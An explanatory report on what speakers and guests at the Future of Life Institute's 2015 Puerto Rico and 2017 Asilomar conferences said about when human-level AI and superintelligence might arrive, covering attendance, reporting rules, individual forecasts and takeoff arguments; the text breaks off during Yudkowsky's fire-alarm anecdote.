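# What the 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar AI conferences said about when superintelligence would arrive

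## The two conferences, their organisers and their rules on reporting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of powerful technologies. In January 2015, less than a year after its founding, it held an invitation-only conference on the future of artificial intelligence for about eighty people in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Two years later it held a larger one at Asilomar, the conference ground on the Californian coast where biologists had met in 1975 to agree limits on genetic engineering. At both conferences, AI researchers and company heads met economists, lawyers, philosophers and people who had written about the dangers of AI. Part of each programme dealt directly with whether machines would ever match human beings, when, and what would come after.

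### The terms

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as people. This definition comes from *Life 3.0* (2017), by Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president. A program that beats every chess champion doesn't meet it if people are still better at some other cognitive task. The book defines superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond human level.

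A machine that can do any cognitive task can also do AI research. It might therefore design a better version of itself, which then designs a better one still, and if this cycle repeats quickly, the result is superintelligence. This process is called an intelligence explosion (Tegmark treats "singularity" as a synonym). The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, however it happens, is called the takeoff. A fast takeoff would take days, and a slow one would take decades.

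So a predicted date for superintelligence is the predicted date of human-level AI plus the expected length of the takeoff. If two people both expect human-level AI in 2040, but one expects the takeoff to last two years and the other sixty, their dates for superintelligence are 58 years apart.

A forecast of when some level of AI will arrive is called a timeline. Forecasters usually state it as a 50% date, the year by which they think human-level AI is as likely as not to exist. This is a weaker claim than predicting that it will arrive in that year. Someone with a 50% date of 2050 can consistently think there is a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 10% chance that it takes until after 2150. Pollsters tend to report the median of these dates, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. An answer of "a thousand years" moves a median of 2050 no further than an answer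 of 2070 does, so the median is stable but hides how far apart the respondents are.

### Why FLI wanted both groups in one room

Tegmark founded FLI in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard doctoral student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. About thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area came to a first meeting at the Tegmarks' house that March. They agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but that the first big job was to make AI safety research mainstream. The panel at the public launch at MIT in May still covered topics from synthetic biology to "long-term AI and singularity scenarios", which was Tallinn's subject (Tegmark 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*).

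Tegmark describes the obstacle as social. The people who had worked most on the long-term dangers, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, were not AI researchers by profession. Most AI researchers dismissed such talk as Luddite scaremongering, and the few who were worried often kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmists. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist and blogger who attended, retells a story from one of the talks that fits this account. A postdoc hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, and later found out that the professor had been hiding the same interest from everyone else.

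FLI was an unknown group of outsiders with an awkward subject, and its founders planned the Puerto Rico conference with that in mind. They kept the press out, chose a beach resort in January and used Tallinn's money so that they could charge nothing. They picked the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tegmark gives most weight to recruiting Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, because Russell's name helped to bring in others. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven, nine of whom did AI research or ran an AI company. Those nine included research leaders from Google and Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought a year earlier, so the committee's invitations appeared to come from the field itself.

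Tegmark says openly that he wanted a meeting where people could clear up misunderstandings and forge a consensus. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the meeting an awkward place to measure how much people disagreed.

### Tegmark's map of the dispute

Tegmark sorts opinion by two questions, when human-level AI will come and whether it will be a good thing, and arrives at three camps.

The digital utopians welcome it and mostly expect it within twenty to a hundred years. His main example is Google co-founder Larry Page. At a party in July 2015, he heard Page argue that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution. He also counts among them the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by reward), who defended the position at Puerto Rico.

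The techno-skeptics think superhuman AI is so hard to build that it is centuries away, and that worrying about it now is silly. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was 100% sure superhuman AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark emailed to ask whether he meant 99%, Brooks said no.

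Tegmark and Russell belong to the beneficial-AI movement. Its members think that human-level AI is a real possibility this century and that a good outcome is not guaranteed, so safety research should start early.

Tegmark, an organiser, drew up this classification from inside one of the camps, and only the skeptics are defined by their timeline. A utopian and a member of the beneficial-AI movement can expect superintelligence in the same year and still disagree about whether to worry. To belong to the movement, it is enough to think that the chance of superintelligence this century is well above zero. The camps also overlap. Tegmark writes that Ng does care about AI safety and puts near-term problems first simply because his timelines are longer. People who are convinced that the outcome will be bad have no separate camp, and Tegmark's chart puts them under "Luddites".

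### Who came

By that map, one camp's best-known advocates were missing from Puerto Rico. Neither Ng nor Brooks appears in FLI's group photograph or in its attendee biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015). Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also publicly doubted that human-level AI was near, and they don't appear in either source. However, Tegmark reports that a few researchers at the conference guessed at hundreds of years or more.

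At Asilomar, by contrast, the guests included Ng, LeCun and Etzioni. All three are listed in the guest booklet, FLI's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), but Brooks is not. Etzioni's presence is the most telling, because two of his critics were also guests. A few months earlier, in 2016, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had published a reply to one of his articles, which the Future of Humanity Institute lists under the title *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The programme, in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, puts LeCun and Etzioni on the panel about human-level AI and Ng, probably the most quoted sceptic, on a panel about automation and work.

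The biographies also allow a rough count by field and employer. Four organisations in the table existed largely or wholly to work on catastrophic risks, including AI: FLI, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky worked. The count includes their founders and staff but not outside associates.

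| | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests | 79 | 149 with a biography |
| Researchers in AI or nearby computer science | about 30 | about 65 |
| Google and DeepMind | 11 | 18 |
| OpenAI | did not yet exist | 7 |
| The four risk organisations | about 18 | about 23 |
| Ng, LeCun, Etzioni, Brooks | none | the first three |

The total of 79 is from FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The other rows are based on short biographies, and a different reader would classify a few people differently, but the proportions would stay about the same. AI researchers made up less than half of either meeting, so a show of hands among "the AI researchers at Puerto Rico" could have involved about thirty people at most. Nearly a quarter of the 2015 guests came from four small organisations that already took the risks of advanced AI seriously, a far larger share than those organisations had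 at any ordinary AI conference. At Asilomar their share was closer to 15 percent, but they were still prominent. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or sat on panels, according to the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

Google was almost the only large technology company represented at the 2015 conference. The biographies include nobody then employed by Facebook, Baidu, IBM, Apple or Amazon. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft sat on the organising committee but is in neither the photograph nor the biographies. By 2017 each of those companies had at least one guest. The guests still came from a narrow range of countries, and Siskind noted that those at Asilomar were mostly American and European and lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

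Shared guests and funding make it harder to treat the meetings as two separate readings of expert opinion. At least 45 of the Puerto Rico guests returned for Asilomar, where they made up nearly a third of the list. By then, many guests also had financial ties to the host. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had pledged at Puerto Rico to fund a safety research programme, and FLI reported awarding $7.1 million in grants in 2015. The Asilomar conference immediately followed a two-day workshop for the recipients, where 25 people spoke as grant winners, according to Conn's programme. Russell, Bostrom and Bart Selman of Cornell were among them, and all three then sat on the main conference's panel on superintelligence. Musk and Tallinn, who were also on the panel, were sponsors of the event.

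Attendees at both conferences leaned towards taking advanced AI seriously, and a sceptic who spoke up at Asilomar did so against some social pressure, though this does not mean that anyone was insincere. Siskind, who liked the conference a great deal, thought it had created a shared belief that everyone valued AI alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

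### What could leave the room

FLI announced that Puerto Rico would run under "Chatham House Rules", but the rule it described was different. The actual Chatham House Rule lets participants use whatever they hear, provided that they do not reveal who said it or who else was present. Under that rule, a guest could have reported that an unnamed speaker expected human-level AI by 2030. FLI instead said that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without their permission. This was stricter about content, since even an anonymous report needed the speaker's consent. FLI was much less strict about identity, and published the guests' names, their biographies and a captioned group photograph. Outsiders therefore know rather little about what the guests said to each other, though they know in some detail who attended.

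Most speakers gave permission for their slides to be shared, according to FLI's *AI conference* (2015). The programme names 17 speakers and links to slides for 13 of them. The other four are two law professors, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The lack of slides from Musk and Hassabis matters because they spoke in the two sessions on human-level AI and the intelligence explosion, and each ran a company with a stake in the subject. The programme links to no recordings. The slides show what speakers planned to argue but not how they replied to hostile questions, and there are no slides from the panel discussions that followed the talks.

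Asilomar ran under what FLI called a "FrieNDA", a pun on "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), and FLI posted only the videos and slides that their speakers approved. Conn expected that to be almost everything, and for the main conference it nearly was. The two panels most relevant to timelines, one on whether and when human-level AI would come and one on what would follow it, are both on video. These videos are much the best evidence from either meeting because viewers can hear the questions and answers, including any hesitation, though every speaker had a chance to veto the recordings. The programme links to neither video nor slides for the talk that Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, gave in the superintelligence session.

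The rest of the record comes from memory, mainly in two accounts. Tegmark's book is detailed but friendly to the meetings, which he had organised and wanted to succeed. Siskind had less at stake, but conference policy discouraged reporting who said what, so he wrote up themes with almost no names attached. Neither account helps with the workshop before the Asilomar conference. One panel there was titled "Will we ever build human-level AI?" and another "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" This was as direct as either conference got about the two numbers needed to date superintelligence, which are the arrival date of human-level AI and the time from there to superintelligence. FLI's programme doesn't link to a recording of either panel.

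## What speakers at Puerto Rico in 2015 said about human-level AI and an intelligence explosion

Only one speaker at Puerto Rico, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, left slides that put probabilities on the arrival of human-level AI. In an introductory talk on the morning of Saturday 3 January 2015, he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving. The next morning, Demis Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University spoke in a session on how and when people would create human-level AI. Late that afternoon, Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in a session on the intelligence explosion.

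### Why "when" and "what then" had separate sessions

The organisers devoted the morning to whether human-level AI would happen, when, and whether it would come through engineering, whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain as software) or some other route. They left questions about "what will happen" until four in the afternoon, along with ethics and whether machines would have goals. The Future of Life Institute's programme gives no reason for the split, but a likely one is that it let people with very different timelines take part in both halves. The afternoon's questions started from "If an intelligence explosion happens", so a researcher who thought human-level AI was two centuries away could still discuss precautions. In the morning, a researcher could say it was close without having to defend a view on whether it was dangerous.

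The organisers did not ask in their written questions how long the takeoff would last. With the afternoon's title, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", they invited speakers to say whether one would happen at all, but the questions listed under it were about outcomes.

### Sutton's even chance by 2040

In *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton said he thought human-level AI was possible, because if people are biological machines, scientists will eventually work out how they function. Engineers could then improve on the design, since they have materials that evolution lacked and can try things much faster. His answer to whether it would actually happen was "Very probably, say 90%". He thought humanity might destroy itself first, but that otherwise too many independent actors stood to gain for anyone to forbid it.

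Sutton wrote that no one knows when human-level AI will arrive, and he called his numbers an educated guess. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving at some point, with 50% before 2040 and 40% after. Assuming it does arrive, the chance by his numbers that it comes before 2040 is 56%. If the probability between 2030 and 2040 is spread evenly, the median arrival date under that assumption is about 2038.

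Sutton didn't explain how he derived his dates from evidence. Right after giving the forecast, he showed a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, with a version of Moore's law in which the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 100,000 times as much in 2040 as in 2015. He then argued from the history of the field that computing power was what mattered. In chess, Go, language processing and image recognition, researchers had thought that human ideas were the key, but each time large-scale search or learning from large amounts of data had worked better. He concluded that researchers should design only general principles and algorithms, and "leverage computation and data to determine the rest".

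His own plan followed this lesson. Robots would generate a stream of sensory data, and a learning system would come to understand the world entirely by predicting and controlling that stream. Researchers would first have to solve what he called a key technical problem, how to make a program learn efficiently as it goes along, including about ways of behaving other than the one it is currently following.

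The history is good evidence that more computation helps, but it doesn't show how much is enough, so the dates are still a guess. In the slides, Sutton also extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017. His forecast was about eight years too late, even though AlphaGo combined search with large-scale learning, the sort of method he had recommended. One miss is little evidence about 2040, but it shows that someone can be right about what drives progress and still get the date badly wrong.

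He was much vaguer about superintelligence. In a table of milestones in the history of life, he listed artificial intelligence with a question mark for its date and put superintelligence on the next line, without saying how long the gap would be. He expected the new beings to be "inevitably much more powerful than our current selves". A year later, in the abstract for a February 2016 lecture at the University of British Columbia, he wrote that artificial superintelligences "are not imminent, but they may well occur within our lifetimes". He had used nearly the same phrase about human-level AI at Puerto Rico, so he probably didn't expect a takeoff lasting many decades, though he never gave a length.

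### Russell's case for starting early

Russell gave no forecast. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he listed the belief that superintelligence is "right around the corner" as a misconception, and added that few AI researchers held it. But he said that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict, and that a non-negligible possibility of superintelligence in the medium term is reason enough to work on the problem now. His argument doesn't depend on agreement about dates, only on the probability not being tiny and safety work taking a long time.

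On one slide, Russell imagined an email in which an alien civilisation warns humanity that it will arrive in 30–50 years, and humanity's server sends back an out-of-office reply. In an earlier version, from an article Russell wrote with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, the aliens say only that they will arrive "in a few decades" (quoted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015*, 2015). Russell presumably chose a range he found plausible, but he was making an analogy about complacency and did not predict a date between 2045 and 2065.

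He told a story from physics in reply to people who say it will never happen. On 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story is a reason to doubt the kind of certainty that Rodney Brooks had expressed to Tegmark a few weeks before the conference. It is weaker evidence that a breakthrough is near, because physicists took another nine years to produce a controlled chain reaction.

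Russell also seems to have disagreed with Sutton about what could support a forecast. Sutton called Moore's law "the computational megatrend". Russell listed "IQ follows Moore's Law" as a misconception, without written explanation. On the previous slide, he had objected to giving machines an IQ at all and predicted that they would develop along several narrow corridors of ability, with general intelligence coming later. If he is right, a chart of computing power is of little use for predicting when general intelligence will arrive.

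### The morning session: George and Mitchell

Hassabis was the first speaker listed for Sunday morning, but no slides or recording of his talk are available, so any date he gave is unknown. He also spoke at a symposium in New York a year later. The Future of Life Institute reported that there was much less agreement there about whether or when human-level AI would come than about the progress already made.

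George wanted to build AI on principles taken from the brain. In *Working towards human-level intelligence*, he contrasted an "old brain", which reacts to the world without modelling it, with the neocortex, the part of the mammalian brain that he credited with building models. He grouped reinforcement learning, Sutton's speciality, with the old brain, along with back-propagation, the standard way to train neural networks. He said such methods need huge numbers of examples and produce black boxes with little capacity for imagination or planning. The neocortex, he said, works in a "magic middle", with assumptions general enough to serve both sight and hearing but specific enough to allow quick learning. As evidence, he cited a program that solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, after fewer than 1,000 training examples.

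Sutton and George disagreed about how to reach human-level AI. Sutton thought researchers should build in as little as possible, while George thought that most of what they had to discover was the right assumptions to build in. The CAPTCHA result supports George on efficiency, but reading distorted letters is a narrow task, so the result can't show that the same assumptions would carry over to language or planning.

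George then asked whether researchers would solve "the fundamental research problems" within a given number of years. He answered "No way" for within five years, "Small possibility" for five to ten years, and "> 50%" for ten to twenty years. Counting from the conference, he thought it more likely than not that they would solve them by 2035. This is a different milestone from the one Sutton dated to 2040, because once researchers have the principles, someone still has to build a machine that does everything people do. George gave no estimate for that step.

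In his last slides, George argued that an intelligence explosion would limit itself, because a machine can learn about the world only as fast as the world supplies data. He cited the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let X be the state of the world, Y the data a machine has collected, and Z anything the machine computes from Y alone. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the amount of information one quantity carries about another. Processing the same data again therefore cannot add information about the world. George gave the example of a superhuman AI created before anyone understood gravity or the earth's motion. He asked how long it would need to find out that the earth takes 365 days to go round the sun.

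The theorem is sound, but it limits machines less than George needed it to. A machine can get far better at using information it already has. A chess program, for example, can improve enormously with no new facts about the outside world, because the rules already determine the best moves. Good theory also shortens the time needed for observation. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the orbit of Ceres, which takes more than four and a half years to circle the sun, from about forty days of observations, though he had Newton's laws, which George's machine would have to discover first. Some kinds of progress would still be slow, since no machine can know how a ten-year drug trial ends before the ten years are up. AI research is less likely to be slowed in this way, because most of its experiments run on computers.

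In *Raising a Computer*, Mitchell argued that researchers would never understand intelligence until they raised machines that learn many different things, in stages, over years of varied experience. He had been trying this since January 2010 with NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that read the web around the clock. It started with a list of categories and relations and about a dozen examples of each. Every day it had to extract more facts and learn to read better than the day before. After five years it held 90 million candidate beliefs, and its human trainers corrected it only about 2.4 times a month for each category or relation.

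NELL also learned rules of inference. For example, if an athlete plays for a team and the team plays a sport, it concluded with 93% confidence that the athlete plays that sport. Mitchell listed abilities that NELL lacked, including a deep understanding of single sentences, a grasp of time, goals and a body. He gave no date for human-level AI. The two 50% figures near the start of his slides show how he split his research bets between NELL and brain imaging.

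The four panelists were Sutton, the AI researchers Joscha Bach and Francesca Rossi, and Richard Mallah of the software company Cambridge Semantics. None of them left a published record of what they said in the discussion. Brain emulation, the only alternative the organisers had named, got little support on the slides. Sutton listed it under "I should also mention", and George wanted to use the brain's principles without copying the brain.

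### The afternoon session: Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk

Bostrom began *The Road Ahead* with the results of four surveys on high-level machine intelligence, which the surveys defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The combined results gave a 10% chance of it by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The four groups' 50% dates ranged from 2040 to 2050, and their 90% dates from 2065 to 2093. Sutton had the same 50% date as the combined surveys but was more doubtful about the long run, never going above 90% for any year, however distant.

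Bostrom's next slide was the only one from either day to show both the time until takeoff and the length of the takeoff, which he marked on a curve of a system's ability over time. He added an intermediate takeoff, lasting months or years, to the slow kind and the fast kind, which on his scale could take only minutes. The curve rose past the level of a single human and then past that of civilisation as a whole. Between those levels he marked a "crossover", which in his book *Superintelligence* means the point after which the system itself does most of the work of improving it. He gave no probabilities for the three speeds. The closest he came was a line in his summary of the book saying that takeoff "might be rather fast".

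The rest of Bostrom's talk was about preparation. His employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, described the talk's subject as the road ahead for superintelligence safety research. The only time horizon of his own that he gave was "0-2 yrs", for building up research organisations.

Selman's *Intelligence Explosion*, which shared the session's title, described how the mood among AI researchers had changed but did not answer the question the title raised. He had co-chaired a panel on long-term AI for the field's main professional association in 2008–2009, and its members had seen no great urgency. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of researchers felt differently. The main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years of trying. Older planning and reasoning techniques had assumed that the machine would be told what was in front of it, and researchers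 could now connect them to systems that saw and heard.

He also pointed out that almost nobody had predicted this. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them before computing power and data grew by several orders of magnitude. That supports Sutton's view of what drives progress and Russell's view that nobody can predict when it will happen.

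Selman still saw large unknowns, chiefly in language and common sense. He gave the example of a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where people know at once that "it" means the table. He credited the example to Oren Etzioni, one of the sceptics not at the conference. Mitchell had made the same point that morning with sentences about a girl who catches a butterfly "with the net" or "with the spots". Such examples don't settle whether these unknowns are one remaining obstacle or nearly the whole problem. Selman wrote that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI "and beyond" as approaching, but he did not say how many researchers or how soon.

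Robert McMillan's Wired report, *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), recounts a story from Tallinn's talk about a lunch at which Hassabis showed him a program that had taught itself the arcade game Breakout. Tallinn admired it as an engineer, but he also thought he was watching a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with "a sudden demonstration of an unexpected intellectual capability". If abilities can appear without notice, a slow average rate of progress doesn't guarantee a warning. However, Breakout is very different from AI research, and a program that masters one game quickly doesn't show that machines could improve themselves quickly. CIO's *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn claims AI development is different this time* (2015) reports that Tallinn said in April 2015 that the current surge in AI was "different" from the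 earlier ones that had ended in disappointment.

Almost no record remains of Musk's talk. Wired reported that he took the stage to discuss an intelligence explosion, but did not report his argument or any date. There is also no record of the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the term "singularity". This is probably the most important missing record from the conference, since the panellists had developed and conflicting views on the question in the session's title. Shanahan told Wired afterwards that "It's hard to predict exactly what's going on", and McMillan reported that he was more concerned with the nearer effects of AI on society.

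### How far the speakers agreed on arrival

In the slides, every speaker who addressed the question treated human-level AI as something research could reach, and none expected it within a few years. Several thought progress had sped up. The slides otherwise contain one forecast of human-level AI, one forecast of a research milestone and one set of survey results, which is too little to call 2040 the view of the speakers, let alone of the conference.

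Guests who wrote about the subject afterwards gave even less precise estimates. A month later, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that human-level AI was "decades away at least, according to most experts and surveys", and possibly centuries. He meant this as reassurance that there was time to prepare. His estimate doesn't fit well with that of Sutton, who had just given a one-in-four chance of arrival within fifteen years. The charity evaluator GiveWell also attended, and its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* says only that it appears possible for machines to overtake people in the coming decades.

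In June 2015 Nate Soares, another guest, answered questions online as the new head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He listed among his main uncertainties how many major insights researchers still needed to reach strong AI, and how many more "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapse, lay ahead. He also said that some of the people he dealt with thought AI was "hundreds and hundreds of years off". No such view appears on the Puerto Rico slides, although Tegmark heard guesses of that length when the organisers polled the guests, so the slides make the guests look more united than they were.

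George and Bostrom disagreed in their slides about an intelligence explosion. George thought that limits on data would prevent uncontrolled growth, while Bostrom thought that the takeoff might be over in days. George presented his argument in the morning and was not on the afternoon panel, and no exchange between the two men in Puerto Rico on this question has been published.

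## The 2017 Asilomar panel on whether and when human-level AI would be built

On the morning of Saturday 7 January 2017, attendees at Asilomar spent three hours on human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil and Yann LeCun gave talks. Hassabis and LeCun then joined a panel with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Guru Banavar of IBM, Oren Etzioni, Tom Gruber of Apple and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab. Kurzweil, the speaker best known for expecting human-level AI soon, was not on the panel.

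According to Conn's programme, the organisers asked whether human-level AI would happen, "and if so, when and how". They also asked what obstacles remained and how to keep future systems from crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked. The programme links to slides from only one of the morning's talks, LeCun's. Bengio's slides are from a talk he had given the day before. Hassabis, Kurzweil and the panel are available only on video, so this section uses statements they made on other occasions, and they may have put things differently on the day.

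### What LeCun and Bengio thought was missing

LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, named one main obstacle, machines' lack of common sense. By common sense he meant the ability to fill in blanks, such as what is behind an object, what will happen next or what must have happened earlier. His example was "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", where "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader has to know how things fit into containers. Researchers call such a puzzle a Winograd schema.

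LeCun thought machines could not get common sense from supervised learning, in which people label every training example, though nearly all working AI at the time depended on it. He argued from the amount of information each method supplies. A program learning by reward gets a few bits per trial, and one learning from labels gets between ten and ten thousand. A program that predicts the next frames of a video gets millions, though many are unreliable. He quoted a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10^14 connections and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so experience would have to supply around 10^5 constraints per second to set all those connections, and only the senses deliver that much.

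The calculation is a good reason to want machines that learn by prediction. It is weaker as a description of the brain, because it assumes that experience has to set every connection separately. It is also not evidence about how long the research would take.

LeCun wanted a system that would contain a simulator of the world and test actions in it before taking them, an idea he credited to a 1991 paper by Richard Sutton. The hard part was handling uncertainty, because a program trained to minimize its average error on the next video frame predicts the average of all plausible futures, which is a blur. LeCun's best hope was the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces predictions and a second is trained to distinguish them from real data, so it can learn to reject blurry averages. He showed predictions of five frames and of fifty (about two seconds of ordinary video), and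 wrote that "we are far from a complete solution".

Bengio (2017), in *Creating Human-Level AI*, used the heading "Still Far Away". He too pointed out that every industrial success so far relied on supervised learning. The resulting networks also cheated, for example by reporting an animal because the background was green. He listed seven things that were missing:

- learning without labels
- discovery of underlying causes
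- planning that extends to completely new situations
- enough computing power for models that could hold human-level knowledge
- handling of very different time scales
- real understanding of language
- a large store of knowledge that would let a machine learn from a single example

Bengio was more hopeful when explaining why deep learning worked. A network can learn separately whether a person in a picture wears glasses, is female or is a child, and then recognise combinations it has never seen. Twenty such yes-or-no features produce about a million combinations, far too many for a method that needs examples of each. The number of examples a network needs grows roughly in line with the number of features.

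Neither man gave a year in his slides. Their lists overlap a great deal, and later work supported part of their diagnosis. LeCun had included missing words among the blanks a machine should learn to fill in, and from 2018 language models trained on roughly that task made rapid progress. The adversarial networks he had called "extremely promising" contributed little to that progress. It would have been hard to derive a date from his views on either the kind of learning that would matter or the tool for it.

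### The dates on record for the other speakers

Kurzweil had predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. His evidence is the long exponential growth in computing power per dollar. Sutton had used a chart of the same trend at Puerto Rico, but he gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040.

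Two days before the panel, Etzioni criticized this kind of forecast in an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly (Webb 2017, *What AI needs is a dose of realism*). He described people like Kurzweil as "fantastically optimistic" and lacking data. He put Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk at the opposite extreme, among people who are very afraid.

At a 2015 event in Seattle about life in 2035, Etzioni said progress was so slow that human-level intelligence would not arrive "even in 20 years", according to Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*. GeekWire reported his reason, that hardware was improving exponentially and AI software was not. He and Kurzweil therefore agreed about the chips but disagreed about whether better chips would bring better AI. The history Sutton had told at Puerto Rico, in which more computation kept beating human ideas,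 supports Kurzweil's view. Etzioni was right that a chart of computing power doesn't measure intelligence, but he also needed a way to measure progress towards general intelligence to show that it was slow.

Hassabis left no written date from the session. In an undated clip, *Demis Hassabis: Transfer learning is key to AGI*, he said a main obstacle was transferring knowledge from one domain to a completely new one. He said he had played so many board games that he would always bring earlier experience to a new one, which no machine could yet do. He thought the solution was to form concepts abstracted from the details of the setting in which they were first learned.

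His company had also just produced striking evidence of progress. In the week before the panel, a new version of AlphaGo won sixty online games in a row against top professionals. Slate Star Codex reported that guests talked about its strategies, some of which human masters had dismissed centuries ago. Scott Siskind wondered, half in jest, whether people might have "twenty or thirty years" to apply what Go had taught them before AI took over other fields. Etzioni, however, later wrote in an article quoted in *Response to Oren Etzioni* that most of the so-called AI in these games was human work to frame the problem and design the solution. If so, a win at Go provides little evidence about transfer, which Hassabis thought was missing.

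Schmidhuber had proposed a date of around 2040 in a 2006 essay. He argued that the gaps between the most important events in history keep shrinking, in a pattern that converges around then. He acknowledged that the pattern might be an illusion caused by how people remember the past. This seems a serious problem for the forecast, because anyone listing important events will remember more of the recent ones.

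The written record has no forecast from the session by the other three panelists, Gruber, Dragan and Banavar. Gruber had helped create Apple's assistant Siri, and Dragan studied how robots can work with people. Banavar had led work on IBM's Watson systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017) describes these systems as designed to "augment human expertise", which is a different aim from building a machine that can do everything people do.

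| Speaker | Date or range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 (since 1999) | Exponential growth in computing power |
| Schmidhuber | Around 2040 (2006) | Shrinking gaps between major historical events |
| Etzioni | After 2035 (2015) | AI software improves slowly |
| Bengio | "Still Far Away", no year (Asilomar) | Seven missing pieces |
| LeCun | No year (Asilomar) | Machines lack common sense and can't yet predict well |
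| Hassabis | No year (undated clip) | Machines can't transfer knowledge to new domains |
| Dragan, Banavar, Gruber | Nothing in writing | |

Every predicted year in the table was given before the conference, so the table can't show whether anyone changed their mind there. Opinions outside the conference varied at least as much. IEEE Spectrum asked Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and others whether and when human-level AI would be built, and published their answers in a June 2017 special issue under the title *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017).

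Three days before the main panel, the grant recipients' workshop held a panel called "Will we ever build human-level AI?" The panelists were Schmidhuber, Bart Selman, machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, and roboticist Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon. Only Schmidhuber was on both panels. Only the title and the four names are on record. The nearest guide to what Selman might have said is his Puerto Rico slides, which described large unknowns in language and common sense.

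### Yudkowsky's question

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay about why people would not agree that human-level AI was close until it had practically arrived. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone usually reported it, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke did so only about 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm was useful mainly because it lets everybody leave without looking foolish. He argued that there would never be one for AI, because people could dispute every warning sign.

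One of his illustrations was a panel at a conference he didn't name. He wrote that most of the famous researchers on it agreed that human-level AI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. During questions, he asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within the next two years.

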